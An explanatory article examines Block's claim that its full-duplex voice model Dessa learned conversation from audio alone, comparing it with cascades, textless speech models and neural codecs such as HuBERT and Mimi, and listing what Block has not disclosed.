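# How Block's Dessa learned conversation from audio alone, without text or pretrained models

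## Voice assistants, speech models and what "no text" means

Dessa is a voice model for live spoken conversation. Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, presented it on 23 October 2026. On the project page, *Dessa*, Block writes that it trained the model from scratch on recordings of human conversation, with "No text, no pretrained models".

Most systems that hold spoken conversations depend on text at some stage. Some convert speech into text while they run. Others produce sound directly, but their developers built them on a model already trained on text. A listener cannot tell which from the sound of the reply, so judging Block's claim requires some knowledge of how these systems turn a spoken question into a spoken answer and where they may rely on text.

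### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant which city a mountie on the subway is likely to be in. Mounties are Canadian police officers, so Toronto is a good answer. In the traditional design, three separate programs handle the question in turn. A speech recogniser converts the sound into a transcript. A text language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser converts that reply into sound. Researchers call this chain a cascade.

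According to *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), the chain's main advantage is that it is easy to build. Developers can also read the transcript to find out where a conversation went wrong. But the language model never receives the sound, so it cannot correct the recogniser's mistakes. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) reports an example of this failure with a question about a mountie at a subway. The recogniser turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and the language model chose New York City. The chain also adds delay, because each program has to wait for the previous one's output.

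A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound without passing a transcript from one program to another. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into an encoder, a sequence model and a decoder. The encoder converts the sound wave of the question into a sequence of items, often speech units from a fixed inventory. The sequence model adds the reply to this sequence one item at a time, and the decoder converts the new items into a sound wave. Since the sound of the question reaches the sequence model in some form, a worried tone or a hesitation can in principle affect the answer. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's GPT-4o as a major milestone for this kind of direct interaction.

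A model that takes in sound directly can still rely on text. Billa compared models that accept audio and answer in writing against chains that used the same language model, so that any difference would come from how the audio was handled. One of these models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its chain when sorting spoken news items by topic. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, and when both were wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. Ultravox also gave the same wrong answer as the chain to the mountie question.

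Billa then found words of the transcript emerging in the internal states of Ultravox and a second model, Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the text-related part of those states showed that the models needed it to do their tasks. Qwen2-Audio's answers matched those of its chain less closely, so the resemblance varies. All the open models in the comparison started from text language models, which gave them a written vocabulary for an internal transcript. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that has never received written words.

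### What a transcript leaves out

The sentence "I didn't say she stole the money" can mean several things, depending on which word is stressed. Stressing "I" suggests that somebody else said it, and stressing "say" suggests that the speaker may have hinted at it. Stressing "she" suggests that somebody else stole the money, and stressing "money" suggests that she stole something else. A plain transcript is identical in every case. Block uses a version of this sentence, about stolen computer code, to explain why it wanted a model that works from sound.

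Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) tested this in *StressTest*. A professional actor recorded sentences with different stress patterns, and models had to choose between two interpretations of each recording, so chance was about 50 percent. Human listeners chose correctly 92.6 percent of the time. Most of the speech models scored close to chance, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 77.5 percent. When a chain's recogniser marked the stressed words in the transcript, GPT-4o chose correctly 83.4 percent of the time from the text alone.

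That result qualifies Block's statement that emotion, sarcasm and similar cues are "gone" once speech passes through text. An ordinary transcript does drop them, but developers can add some of them back if they know in advance which ones matter. Stress is relatively easy to preserve by marking the stressed word, but a voice cracking with sadness seems harder to capture with a mark.

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) measured how well text predicts spoken emphasis in English audiobooks. A program labelled each word with one of three levels of emphasis, based on pitch, loudness and word length. Assigning every word its most common level was correct for 62.0 percent of words, while the best text model reached 68.8 percent and the best speech model 84.7 percent. Two people reading the same passage gave a word the same level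 only 63.8 percent of the time. Much of the emphasis is therefore the reader's choice, and no text model can recover it from the page. The recordings are of people reading aloud, and the figures for conversation may differ.

A model can receive sound without making good use of it. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) examined audio models built around language models. In three that used the same family of audio encoder, they could still read intonation and emotion from the data that reached the language model, but the language model used that information poorly. Billa's results fit this finding. On recognising emotions in television dialogue, a chain with an ordinary transcript scored 51.8 percent, while the three open models with direct access to the audio scored between 30.2 and 43.6 percent. Arora and colleagues report the opposite tendency across a wider range of benchmarks,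 with chains strong on meaning and weaker on tone and speaker identity, so the comparison depends heavily on the models and the task.

### Predicting the next item

Text language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. A speech model can learn in the same way if an encoder has first converted recordings into units. Let u_1, u_2, …, u_T be the units of a recording, in order. The model assigns a probability to the whole sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts:

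p(u_1, …, u_T) = ∏ p(u_t | u_1, …, u_(t−1)), with t running from 1 to T

The expression p(u_t | u_1, …, u_(t−1)) is the probability of unit number t, given all the units before it. If the model gives the three units of a recording probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the sequence is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Training compares each prediction with the unit that actually came next and adjusts the model to make that unit more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the unit's probability, which is larger for worse predictions. It is about 0.9 for the unit at 0.4 and about 0.1 for the unit at 0.9. To produce speech, the model selects a unit according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

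The items in the formula don't have to be written. The recording itself supplies the correct answer at every step, so nobody has to transcribe it. Lakhotia and colleagues applied the method to sound alone in *Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (2021), which introduced their model, GSLM, and helped establish the word "textless" for this kind of work. They pointed out that children learn to speak several years before they read, which shows that a learner can acquire language without text. They were also motivated by the many languages that have little written material or no standard spelling.

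Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into predictions. Training from scratch starts from random weights, while other training starts from pretrained weights, which a model acquired in earlier training, often for another purpose. Starting a speech model from the weights of a text language model gives it a head start in vocabulary, grammar and facts, because far more text than speech is available for training. Arora and colleagues cite TWIST, a speech model that is otherwise similar to GSLM but started from the weights of a text model called OPT and scored better on tests of words and grammar.

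"Pre-training" is also the name for the first stage in training a large model, even one that starts from random weights. Block's phrase "no pretrained models" means that Dessa reuses no earlier models, not that it skipped this stage. A model that has gone through only this stage, called a base model, has learned to continue data like the data it was trained on. If those data are conversations, it may respond to the mountie question with an answer, a joke or another question. Developers usually train a model further to make it follow instructions or behave as an assistant.

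### Four meanings of "no text"

A company that describes a voice model as free of text could mean any of four things.

No text during use means the running system neither takes in nor produces written words, even internally as a separate output stream. This excludes the chain and the many speech-to-speech models that generate a written reply alongside the spoken one, such as Moshi, an openly available conversation system from 2024. Chou and colleagues explain in *Flow-SLM* (2025) that a text stream tends to make the speech more coherent, but developers need transcripts to train it.

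No text in training means that the training run on speech included no transcripts, written dialogues or other written words. A system can fail this condition even if it uses no text when it runs, since its developer could have trained it with transcripts.

"No text-initialised weights" means that the speech model did not start from a text language model. This needs a separate check because a model that learns from speech units and produces them can still start from one. TWIST, for example, did both, but its starting weights came from a model trained on text.

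The strictest condition is that a system uses no pretrained component of any kind, which excludes reused speech encoders as well as text models. GSLM does not meet this condition because it relies on HuBERT, a separately pretrained speech encoder. HuBERT learned from sound without transcripts, so GSLM is still textless in the ordinary sense. Arora and colleagues list other systems, among them GLM-4-Voice, whose speech units come from a pretrained speech recogniser. The recogniser learned from transcripts which differences in sound matter, so a model that uses its units benefits indirectly from some of that training.

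| System | No text during use | No text in speech training | No text-initialised weights | No pretrained component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, text model and synthesiser | No | No | No | No |
| Moshi | No | No | No | No |
| TWIST | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GSLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dessa | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |

Block's wording covers all four columns, but the last is open to interpretation. Developers often train the encoder and decoder first and keep them fixed while the sequence model learns. "No pretrained models" could strictly rule out even an encoder that Block had trained itself in an earlier step, or it could rule out only models made for other projects. Block does not specify which, and press reports do not clarify it. *Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model* (Caffier, 2026) quotes the company's announcement for the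 training claim. *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) also attributes the claim to Block, and describes the release as a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations.

### Listening while speaking

Block also calls Dessa full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. A turn-based assistant waits for the user to finish before replying. In human conversation, speech overlaps when people interrupt, laugh during each other's sentences or offer backchannels, which are brief sounds such as "yeah" that show attention without taking the turn.

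A system can have this ability whether or not its developers used text. In *SALM-Duplex* (2025), Hu, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues built a full-duplex model from TinyLlama, a small text language model, and a pretrained speech encoder. The model predicts its written and spoken replies together, with the speech slightly delayed so that it can draw on the text. During training, they gave text errors three times the weight of speech errors. In a test with frequent interruptions, the model stopped talking within 1.5 seconds in 94.5 percent of cases. Tencent's full-duplex system relies even more on text. According to *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026), it starts from a text model with 7 billion weights, and its main training used about 800 billion items of pure text and 5 billion of full-duplex conversation.

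Full-duplex speech without text also existed before Dessa. In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (2022), Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 hours of telephone conversation, with each speaker on a separate track and no transcripts or labels. The model generated both sides of a conversation at once, including laughter, and its turn-taking was more natural than that of a text-based chain of models. However, it only simulated conversations and did not talk live with a person.

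## What Block has said and shown about Dessa

Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and Block, announced Dessa as "the most authentic full-duplex speech model ever built". Almost everything known about the model comes from Block's project page, which was written for a general audience, and from recordings the team posted there and on X. As of early December 2026, Block does not appear to have published a technical paper or released the model to the public.

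### The team

Ragavan Thurairatnam leads the project. Block describes the group as a "(very) small AI research lab" that reports directly to Dorsey, and lists six other researchers, three interns and two former interns. The lab's founders came from a Toronto startup also called Dessa. According to BetaKit's *Toronto machine learning startup Dessa acquired by Square* (2020), Thurairatnam co-founded the startup and was its head of machine learning. BetaKit reports that the startup was founded in 2016 as DeepLearni.ng and began by building machine-learning applications for large companies. Square (2020), as Block was then called, announced its purchase of the startup on 7 February 2020.

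The startup had already worked on artificial speech, imitating the voice of the American podcast host Joe Rogan in 2019. Vice reports that the engineers Hashiam Kadhim, Joe Palermo and Rayhane Mama generated the speech from text, using a system that had learned from recordings of Rogan. Croucher recalls that the startup withheld the model and warned that such technology could help someone impersonate a politician and sway an election.

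Kadhim and Mama are both on the current team, so Block has people with long experience of making realistic voices. But the Rogan system had an easier task than Dessa, because a person wrote the words and the system only supplied the voice. Dessa also has to produce the words and choose when to speak. The team's history therefore helps explain how Dessa could sound convincing, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned language from sound.

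### The training claim

Block says that Dessa learned everything from recordings of people talking. It believes that no earlier model trained only on speech could hold a realistic live conversation. Block gives one figure for the amount of training data and one for the hardware.

Block says Dessa learned language from "hundreds of times fewer words" than large language models. The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) puts the difference at thousands of times. Block uses "thousands" only when comparing the storage needed for spoken and typed words, so the news report probably mixed up the two comparisons.

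Even Block's own figure is imprecise, because the company names no language model for the comparison and gives no word count for either side. It also concedes that text models have more to learn, including programming languages such as C++. A model that learns from fewer words may simply know less, and Block has published no scores showing how much language Dessa acquired. The company lists how efficiently models learn from speech compared with text among the questions it hopes researchers will answer. The figure indicates roughly how much speech Block used, but it is not evidence that a model learns more from a spoken word than from a written one.

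Block says it trained Dessa on a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked AI processors, but does not say for how long. A year of training would involve about fifty times as much computing as a week, so the cost is hard to estimate from the hardware alone. The statement may also cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

### Why Block wanted to learn from speech

Block gives three reasons for the project: curiosity, better understanding between people and AI, and safety. Block wanted to know whether a model could learn to talk as children do, a comparison Lakhotia and colleagues had also drawn. On understanding, Block argues that speech is the most natural way to use an intelligent system and that current products waste it by reducing it to text. On safety, it argues that a voice assistant should be able to hear when a user is in distress.

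The company also explains that few developers have taken this route partly because speech never repeats exactly. The written word "yes" is always the same three letters, so a text model can easily learn what tends to follow it. But two recordings of "yes" differ in pitch, length and loudness, even when the same person says both. A model that learns from sound has to learn without a transcript that the recordings contain the same word.

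Block says that a spoken word also needs thousands of times more bytes than a typed one, and a simple calculation supports this. If a recording stores 24,000 two-byte measurements of the sound wave per second, a word that lasts 0.4 seconds takes up 24,000 × 2 × 0.4 = 19,200 bytes. A typed word of five letters and a space takes up 6 bytes, so the spoken word is 3,200 times larger. At the lower quality of a traditional telephone line, with 8,000 one-byte measurements per second, the ratio falls to about 530.

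If Dessa's training speech contained 300 times fewer words than a text model's data, but each word took up 3,200 times more bytes, the recordings would need about eleven times as much storage as the text. This overstates how hard it is to learn from the audio, because many of those bytes record background noise and fine details of the sound wave. An encoder can compress or discard much of this before the sequence model starts to learn.

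Block also says that Dessa had to learn accents, pauses, breathing, humour and when to interrupt, as well as language. These add to the task, but they can also make prediction easier. For instance, a rising pitch at the end of a sentence may signal a question, which makes an answer more likely to come next.

### The recordings

The project page has six recordings, and Thurairatnam has posted others on X. Block says that the recordings on the page are of live conversations between a person and Dessa, and that nobody steers the model. In one of the six, however, Dessa talks to another company's voice model, GPT-Live-1. Block notes that the developer of GPT-Live-1 has neither reviewed nor endorsed Dessa.

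Each recording has two synchronised tracks, one for each speaker, which makes it easier to hear where the speakers overlap. Block added the subtitles afterwards, so they are not part of the model's output. They may affect a viewer's judgement, since unclear speech is easier to follow with the words on screen.

In the first recording, a person talks with Dessa about its release. Block points to the laughter, which comes mid-sentence, as soon as something is funny. It says that other models wait for the user to finish and then laugh on cue. Nguyen and colleagues had shown in 2022, with simulated telephone conversations, that a model can produce laughter without text. Dessa's laughter is new because it is timed to a live speaker, whose next words were not yet available to the model.

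The same caption says that Dessa gets louder when someone asks it to speak up, and adds, "Nobody taught it that." This is plausible for a model that learns by prediction, because people usually raise their voices when asked to speak up. If the training conversations contained enough of these exchanges, louder speech would become the most probable continuation without a developer programming the behaviour or labelling examples of it. The recording suggests that Dessa learned this pattern, but it does not establish that the model can follow instructions that people seldom give each other in conversation.

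In the anniversary recording, the person surprises Dessa. According to Block, the model gasps "oh my god" under its breath and then replies with "what sounds like teary gratitude". The response fits the situation, and a text-based chain of programs would struggle to produce the quiet gasp unless its text model could specify one and its synthesiser could produce it. But gratitude would also be a fitting response to the same news in plain text, so we can't tell from the recording whether Dessa responded to the words, the speaker's tone or both. A researcher could test this by having someone say the same words in an excited voice and then in a bored one, and comparing the replies.

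Block's case for the model rests on its ability to hear such differences, but the company has not published a test of whether Dessa can tell apart the differently stressed versions of Block's sentence about stolen code. In two further recordings, Block says, Dessa shows a wide range of intonation and speed, and gives a reply to a request for life advice that "sounds genuinely empathetic". Both concern how Dessa speaks, which is easier to judge from a recording than how well it listens.

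Block chose all of this material and does not say how many conversations it recorded, how it picked these or whether it shortened them. If only one conversation in ten went well, a hundred attempts would still produce about ten good recordings, more than enough to fill the page. The recordings therefore show what Dessa can do on some occasions, but judging how reliably it does so would require a random sample of conversations.

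Who is speaking may also affect how well Dessa does in the recordings. Block does not identify the speakers on the page, although Caffier reports that one of the clips on X features a Block intern. Employees who have used the model often would know which subjects it handles well and how to keep a conversation going. The selected clips do include mistakes, however. In the intern's clip, Dessa continues a guessing game after she has told it that it won.

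### How natural it sounds

Journalists who listened to the recordings were impressed by the voice. Caffier calls it "uncannily human" and writes that ChatGPT sounds "downright robotic" next to it. Croucher places Dessa "on the cutting edge of human mimicry". Neither describes talking to the model, and The News International points out that every demonstration has come from Block.

These are favourable first impressions of chosen examples. In a controlled listening test, people would rate recordings without knowing which system produced them or whether one of the speakers was human, and each system would respond to the same situations. The recording with GPT-Live-1 is not such a test, because the two models play different parts in one conversation and Block chose which conversation to publish.

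A good result in such a test would not settle the main claim. Croucher observes that lifelike artificial voices are not new, and that the novelty is in how Dessa learned, which a listening test cannot measure.

### Running the model and getting access

Block says that Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip "or better", without a connection to a data centre. It also says that the model runs faster than real time, taking less than a second to generate a second of sound. Live conversation requires this, because a slower model would fall further behind with every sentence. A fast model can still respond late if it has to collect several seconds of speech before it starts. Block has not published the delay between a person's words and Dessa's response, or specified whether the recordings came from a laptop or a larger machine.

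Dessa can run on a laptop, but it is not publicly available. Block invites AI safety researchers to apply for early access by email and says it is giving access to a small group so that they can find risks the company has not anticipated. Caffier reports that the group already has the model. EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) also describes the access as open, and notes that Block has given no date for a public release. Block has not named the researchers or said whether they receive the model's weights or can only talk to it, or whether they may publish what they find.

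### What Block has not disclosed

EconoTimes also notes that Block's page omits the model's size, the amount of training data and any evaluation results. The page leaves out other details as well.

| Subject | What Block has disclosed | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | Human conversation, with hundreds of times fewer words than text models use | Source, hours, languages, number of speakers and whether they consented |
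| Design | Sound in, sound out; full-duplex | Type of encoder, speech units and sequence model; number of weights |
| Training | From scratch on one GB200 NVL72 | Duration, earlier experiments and any later tuning |
| Performance | Selected recordings; faster than real time | Test scores, frequency of errors and response delay |
| Access | Early access for a small group of safety researchers | Names, terms and any date for public release |

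The source of the recordings affects both the technical claim and the rights of the people in them. Private telephone calls, podcasts and conversations recorded for a fee would differ in style, sound quality and the permission speakers gave. The privacy notice on Block's page does not identify the source, because it covers only information about website visitors. The languages in the recordings are also unclear. The speech Block quotes in its captions is English, and the company describes learning new languages as future research.

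Later tuning would affect how to interpret the recordings. If Dessa is a base model, its warmth and willingness to give advice came from the conversations in its data as a whole. But Block could have trained it further on conversations selected for those qualities, or rewarded it for replies that listeners preferred. Both methods are consistent with a ban on text and with the statement that nobody steers the model during a conversation. But the behaviour would then have emerged less spontaneously from listening than the page implies.

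Early access may fill some of these gaps. Outside researchers who can talk to Dessa freely could measure its errors and delays, and test whether it responds to tone when the words stay the same. It would be harder for them to confirm that no text or pretrained model was used in training, because they would need Block's training records and a description of every component, including the encoder.

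## Turning sound into units a model can predict

Block has not described Dessa's encoder, the part that converts sound into units a sequence model can predict. Developers of speech models usually take the encoder from another project, so the claim of "no pretrained models" depends heavily on how Block built it.

### Why raw sound is hard to predict

A digital recording is a long list of measurements of the sound wave. At 24,000 measurements per second, a five-minute conversation contains 7.2 million. The same conversation is far shorter as text. Kyutai, the French laboratory that built Moshi, estimates in *Moshi* (2024) that a second of English speech corresponds to three or four items of text, or at most 1,200 for five minutes. A sequence model predicts each item separately, taking the earlier ones into account, so predicting 7.2 million would take an enormous amount of computation.

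Most of those predictions would also teach the model little about language. Each measurement is close to the one before it, so a model can guess the next one fairly well by continuing the curve, without recognising any words. *NWT* (Mama, Tyndel and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with video, where a model that predicts individual pixels spends part of its capacity on fine detail that matters less to viewers than the overall structure. Four of the five researchers behind that paper now work on Dessa.

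*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) describes further difficulties with speech. An utterance contains many sounds, and nothing in the recording marks where one ends and the next begins. A speech model also has no ready list of sounds to choose from, whereas a text model starts with a fixed set of letters or word pieces.

An encoder makes the task manageable by dividing the recording into frames and describing each frame with one or a few units from a fixed list. HuBERT's frames last 20 milliseconds, so at 16,000 measurements per second, the units for each frame replace 320 measurements. The information the units keep depends on the encoder's training. HuBERT learned to predict missing speech, so its units favour information about speech sounds. An audio codec learns to rebuild the recording, so its units also have to keep information about the voice and background.

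### Learning speech sounds by filling gaps

HuBERT is a self-supervised encoder, which means it learns to predict answers derived from the recordings themselves. To create those answers, Hsu and colleagues first summarised each frame of 960 hours of English audiobooks in 39 numbers, which describe how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies and how that spread is changing. A standard formula produces the numbers, so this step needs no trained model.

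The researchers then sorted the summaries into 100 groups using k-means clustering. The method starts with 100 centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups settle. Each frame is labelled with its group's number. A vowel that lasts 60 milliseconds might become the labels 17, 17, 62.

Next, they hid parts of each recording and trained a neural network to predict the labels of the hidden frames. They picked 8 percent of the frames at random and hid ten frames from each of those points, so every gap lasted at least 200 milliseconds. If z_t is the label of frame t and X̃ is the recording with its gaps, the network minimises the sum

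−∑ log p(z_t | X̃), taken over the hidden frames

This is the same penalty that a next-item model uses, except that the network uses the audio both before and after a gap. Filling a gap in "she poured milk into her coffee" is easier with information about which sounds can follow each other in English and which words tend to occur together.

The gaps were essential. When Hsu and colleagues calculated the penalty only on frames that weren't hidden, the network mostly learned to reproduce the clustering. They then trained both versions to recognise speech. On a difficult set of audiobooks, the version that had predicted hidden frames got about 18 percent of words wrong, and the other got about 96 percent wrong.

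The first labels were crude. To measure their quality, the researchers compared them with phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, such as the vowels in "bat" and "bet". If y is the phoneme and z the label, the score is

1 − H(y | z) / H(y)

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the phoneme and H(y | z) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. A score of 0 means that the label reveals nothing, and 1 means that it identifies the phoneme. The first 100 groups scored 0.25. The researchers then clustered the trained network's internal states instead of the original summaries, and the score rose to 0.58 with 100 groups and 0.69 with 500. They used the improved labels to train a new network. Crude labels were enough to start this process because they were consistent, with similar sounds tending to receive the same number.

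To obtain semantic units, a developer runs the finished encoder over new recordings, clusters its internal states into groups and keeps only the group numbers. This removes most of what makes a voice recognisable. GSLM, the early textless model, learned from such units. With 500 groups, each unit carries about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500). At 50 frames per second, that is roughly 450 bits per second, compared with 256,000 for the original sound wave at two bytes per measurement.

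HuBERT's training is cumbersome because researchers have to stop between rounds, choose a layer of the network and cluster its states. *SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) combines these steps. It uses two copies of a network, a student that receives the recording with gaps and a teacher that receives all of it. At each of the top eight layers, the student predicts which of 256 groups the teacher's state belongs to. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and the groups adjust throughout training.

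This can fail if the teacher puts nearly every frame into the same few groups, because the student can then predict the answers while learning almost nothing. Matching each layer of the student to the same layer of the teacher made this failure much less likely. Training SpidR took one day on 16 graphics processors, compared with a week for HuBERT, and language models trained on its units also did better, so a small team can train a competitive encoder itself.

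### Testing whether an encoder separates speech sounds

Researchers often compare encoders with the ABX test. A computer receives three recordings, for example A of "bat", B of "bet" and X of another "bat". It measures how far apart the encoder places them and checks whether

d(X, A) < d(X, B)

where d is the distance between two recordings. The encoder makes an error if X is closer to the wrong word, so guessing gives an error rate of 50 percent. In the harder version, one person speaks A and B and another speaks X. The encoder then has to place the second person's "bat" closer to the first person's "bat" than to the first person's "bet".

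Poli and colleagues report that HuBERT's error rate is 3.4 percent when one person speaks all three words and 4.0 percent when a different person speaks X. With harder recordings and different speakers, the rate rises to 6.5 percent. All of these recordings are audiobooks, and conversation is likely to be harder because people mumble, laugh and talk over each other. The figures also apply to the encoder's internal states before clustering reduces them to units.

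A perfect score wouldn't show that an encoder suits a model like Dessa. Block wants Dessa to hear a speaker's expression, but an encoder could represent an angry "bat" and a cheerful one identically and still pass every time. Many researchers want encoders to do this, as Poli and colleagues explain, because they think a model learns language most easily from units that resemble phonemes and leave out the speaker and expression.

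Existing semantic units also fall short of that ideal because they change with recording conditions and neighbouring sounds. The vowel in "bat", for example, may receive a different unit from the same vowel in "cap". The sequence model has to learn that several sequences of units can represent one word.

The ABX test can also introduce text into a textless project indirectly. Setting up the comparisons requires knowing which sounds the recordings contain, and researchers usually get this from transcripts. If a team chooses its encoder by ABX score, transcripts influence the design even though no model trains on them. Most people would still call the result textless. Block has not said whether it used transcripts this way.

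### Compressing sound with a neural codec

A neural codec has an encoder that shortens the recording, a quantiser that converts the result into units, and a decoder that turns the units back into sound. Kyutai's Mimi is a widely used example.

Mimi's encoder shortens the recording in five stages, by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, for a total factor of 1,920. This turns 24,000 measurements per second into 12.5 frames per second. Each frame lasts 80 milliseconds, and the encoder describes it with a vector, a list of 512 numbers.

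The quantiser replaces this vector with entries from codebooks, which are numbered lists of vectors learned during training. A single codebook would have to be enormous to give a good match, so codecs such as Mimi use residual vector quantisation, in which each later codebook approximates the error left by the one before it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder produces a single number, 7.4, and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.4. The second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, so the quantiser picks 2, which leaves 0.4. The third contains −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so it picks 0.3, which leaves 0.1. The quantiser stores the positions of the three chosen entries, and the decoder adds the entries together to get 7.3.

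The procedure for vectors is the same. Let r_0 be the encoder's vector for a frame. For each codebook q, from 1 to Q, the quantiser finds the entry c_q closest to the remaining error r_(q−1) and subtracts it:

r_q = r_(q−1) − c_q

The decoder receives the sum c_1 + c_2 + … + c_Q. Mimi's basic design has eight codebooks with 2,048 entries each, or 16,384 in total. These allow 2,048⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, combinations. A single codebook would need that many entries to offer the same choice.

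The number of bits the codec needs per second follows from these figures:

bitrate = frames per second × codebooks × bits per codebook

Identifying one of 2,048 entries takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so Mimi uses 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second. The original sound wave, with two bytes per measurement, uses 384,000 bits per second, about 350 times as many. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) uses a codec called NanoCodec, which has four codebooks of 4,032 entries at the same frame rate. Each choice takes almost 12 bits, so NanoCodec uses about 600 bits per second.

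During training, the codec compresses and rebuilds recordings, adjusting all three parts to improve the result. Developers can penalise the measured difference between the original and the copy. They can also train a second network to distinguish real recordings from rebuilt ones, and reward the codec when that network classifies a copy as real. *Moshi* reports that Mimi sounded much better when Kyutai dropped the penalty on measured difference and relied on the second network. Listeners rated similarity to the original from 0 to 100, giving this version 81.0 and the version trained with both methods 58.8. They gave the original recordings 90.6.

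### Combining words and voice

A codec's units preserve the voice but don't represent the words well. When Kyutai trained Mimi only to rebuild sound, its first codebook had an error of 23.3 percent on ABX, a test of how well units distinguish similar speech sounds. A sequence model could still learn from such units, but it would also have to learn which differences between them matter for language.

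Kyutai improved the units with distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the output of another. It used WavLM, Microsoft's pretrained, self-supervised speech encoder. While Mimi learned to rebuild recordings, its first codebook was also trained to match WavLM's output for each frame. This made speech sounds easier to tell apart but made the rebuilt audio worse, because one codebook had to serve both purposes. Kyutai then put the WavLM information in a separate codebook and used the other seven for acoustic detail.

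| Version of Mimi | ABX error | Listeners' rating of rebuilt sound |
|---|---|---|
| Without WavLM | 23.3% | 65.9 |
| WavLM information in the first of eight residual codebooks | 6.5% | 57.8 |
| WavLM information in a separate codebook | 8.1% | 64.0 |

The separate codebook recovered most of the lost sound quality but slightly increased ABX errors. SemantiCodec, another codec in Kyutai's comparison, had a respectable listening score of 64.8, but its ABX error was 42.2 percent, close to guessing. Good sound is therefore little evidence that a codec's units make words easy to learn.

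Distillation also solved a problem with live conversation. Encoders like HuBERT and WavLM use sound from both before and after each frame, but the later sound isn't available yet when someone is still speaking. Mimi uses only past sound when it runs, but during training it learned to estimate the output that WavLM produced from whole recordings. Dessa is also limited to past sound, so Block could not have used HuBERT for live speech without adding a delay or changing the encoder.

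Eight units per frame add up to 100 per second of sound, or 30,000 for five minutes. Moshi reduces the work by splitting it between two networks. A large one takes one step per frame, or 3,750 for five minutes, and a smaller one fills in the units within each frame. The acoustic units come one or two frames after the semantic unit, which made Moshi's speech more stable. Kyutai also weighted errors in the semantic unit 100 times as heavily as errors in an acoustic unit, and the speech became easier to understand.

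NanoCodec rounds separate parts of each frame's description to fixed levels. Because its codebooks do not correct each other's errors, a sequence model can predict all four units at once, without a second network. Züfle and colleagues chose NanoCodec partly for this reason.

### Predicting continuous values

Every quantiser throws away the error that remains after its last codebook. A model can avoid this loss by working directly with the encoder's vectors, whose numbers can take any value.

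Continuous values are easy to use as input. HuBERT receives the sound wave and uses group numbers only as the answers it learns to predict. An older model, DiscreteBERT, learned in nearly the same way but received units as input. After further training on ten minutes of transcribed speech, DiscreteBERT got 16.3 percent of words wrong on clean audiobooks, and HuBERT got 9.7 percent wrong. Hsu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to information that DiscreteBERT's quantiser discarded, although the two models also learned from different labels.

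Producing continuous values is harder. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be −1 or 1. A model that minimises the average squared error will predict 0, which never occurs. In speech, this averaging blends two plausible sounds into one that resembles neither. Mama and colleagues note that it makes generated audio muffled and images blurry. A model with discrete units gives each value a 50 percent probability and picks one. A continuous model needs another way to represent several outcomes, such as predicting a range of likely values and drawing one at random.

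*TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system that pairs each item of text with one continuous vector for how it sounds, so the spoken sequence is no longer than the written one. The system retained 98.2 percent of its text model's accuracy on a set of factual questions. But it relies on a pretrained speech recogniser, Whisper, and starts from a text language model, Qwen2.5, so it shows that continuous prediction can work in a voice system but provides little evidence about how well continuous prediction would work without text.

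### Which designs satisfy "no pretrained models"

Most published systems don't meet this condition because reusing an encoder or codec saves a lot of work. *RetroThinker* (2026), for example, builds on Moshi and uses the existing Mimi codec. Züfle and colleagues kept NanoCodec fixed and started from a text model, so they could train their system in two days on four graphics processors with about 2,000 hours of conversation.

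| Design | Text in training | Reuses a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT units, ready-made | No | Yes |
| Mimi, ready-made | No | Yes, and it learned partly from WavLM |
| TASTE2 | Yes | Yes |
| Codec that the team trains only to rebuild sound | No | No |
| Encoder and codec that the team trains itself | No | Only its own encoder |

Mimi was trained with WavLM's help but does not contain its weights or need it to run, so someone who examined only the finished codec could easily miss the connection. If Block had trained a new codec the same way, Dessa would still depend on a pretrained model, even though Block had trained every weight in the running system itself. To settle whether Dessa depends on one, Block would have to disclose which models it used during training as well as which ones Dessa contains.

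A team could work without text or pretrained models by repeating the published steps on its own recordings. It would first train an encoder, starting from random weights, to fill in gaps in speech. HuBERT's first labels come from a formula and SpidR's groups start at random, so neither method requires an earlier model. The team would then train a codec the way Mimi was trained, but with its own encoder in place of WavLM. Finally, it would convert the recordings into units and train the sequence model on those units.

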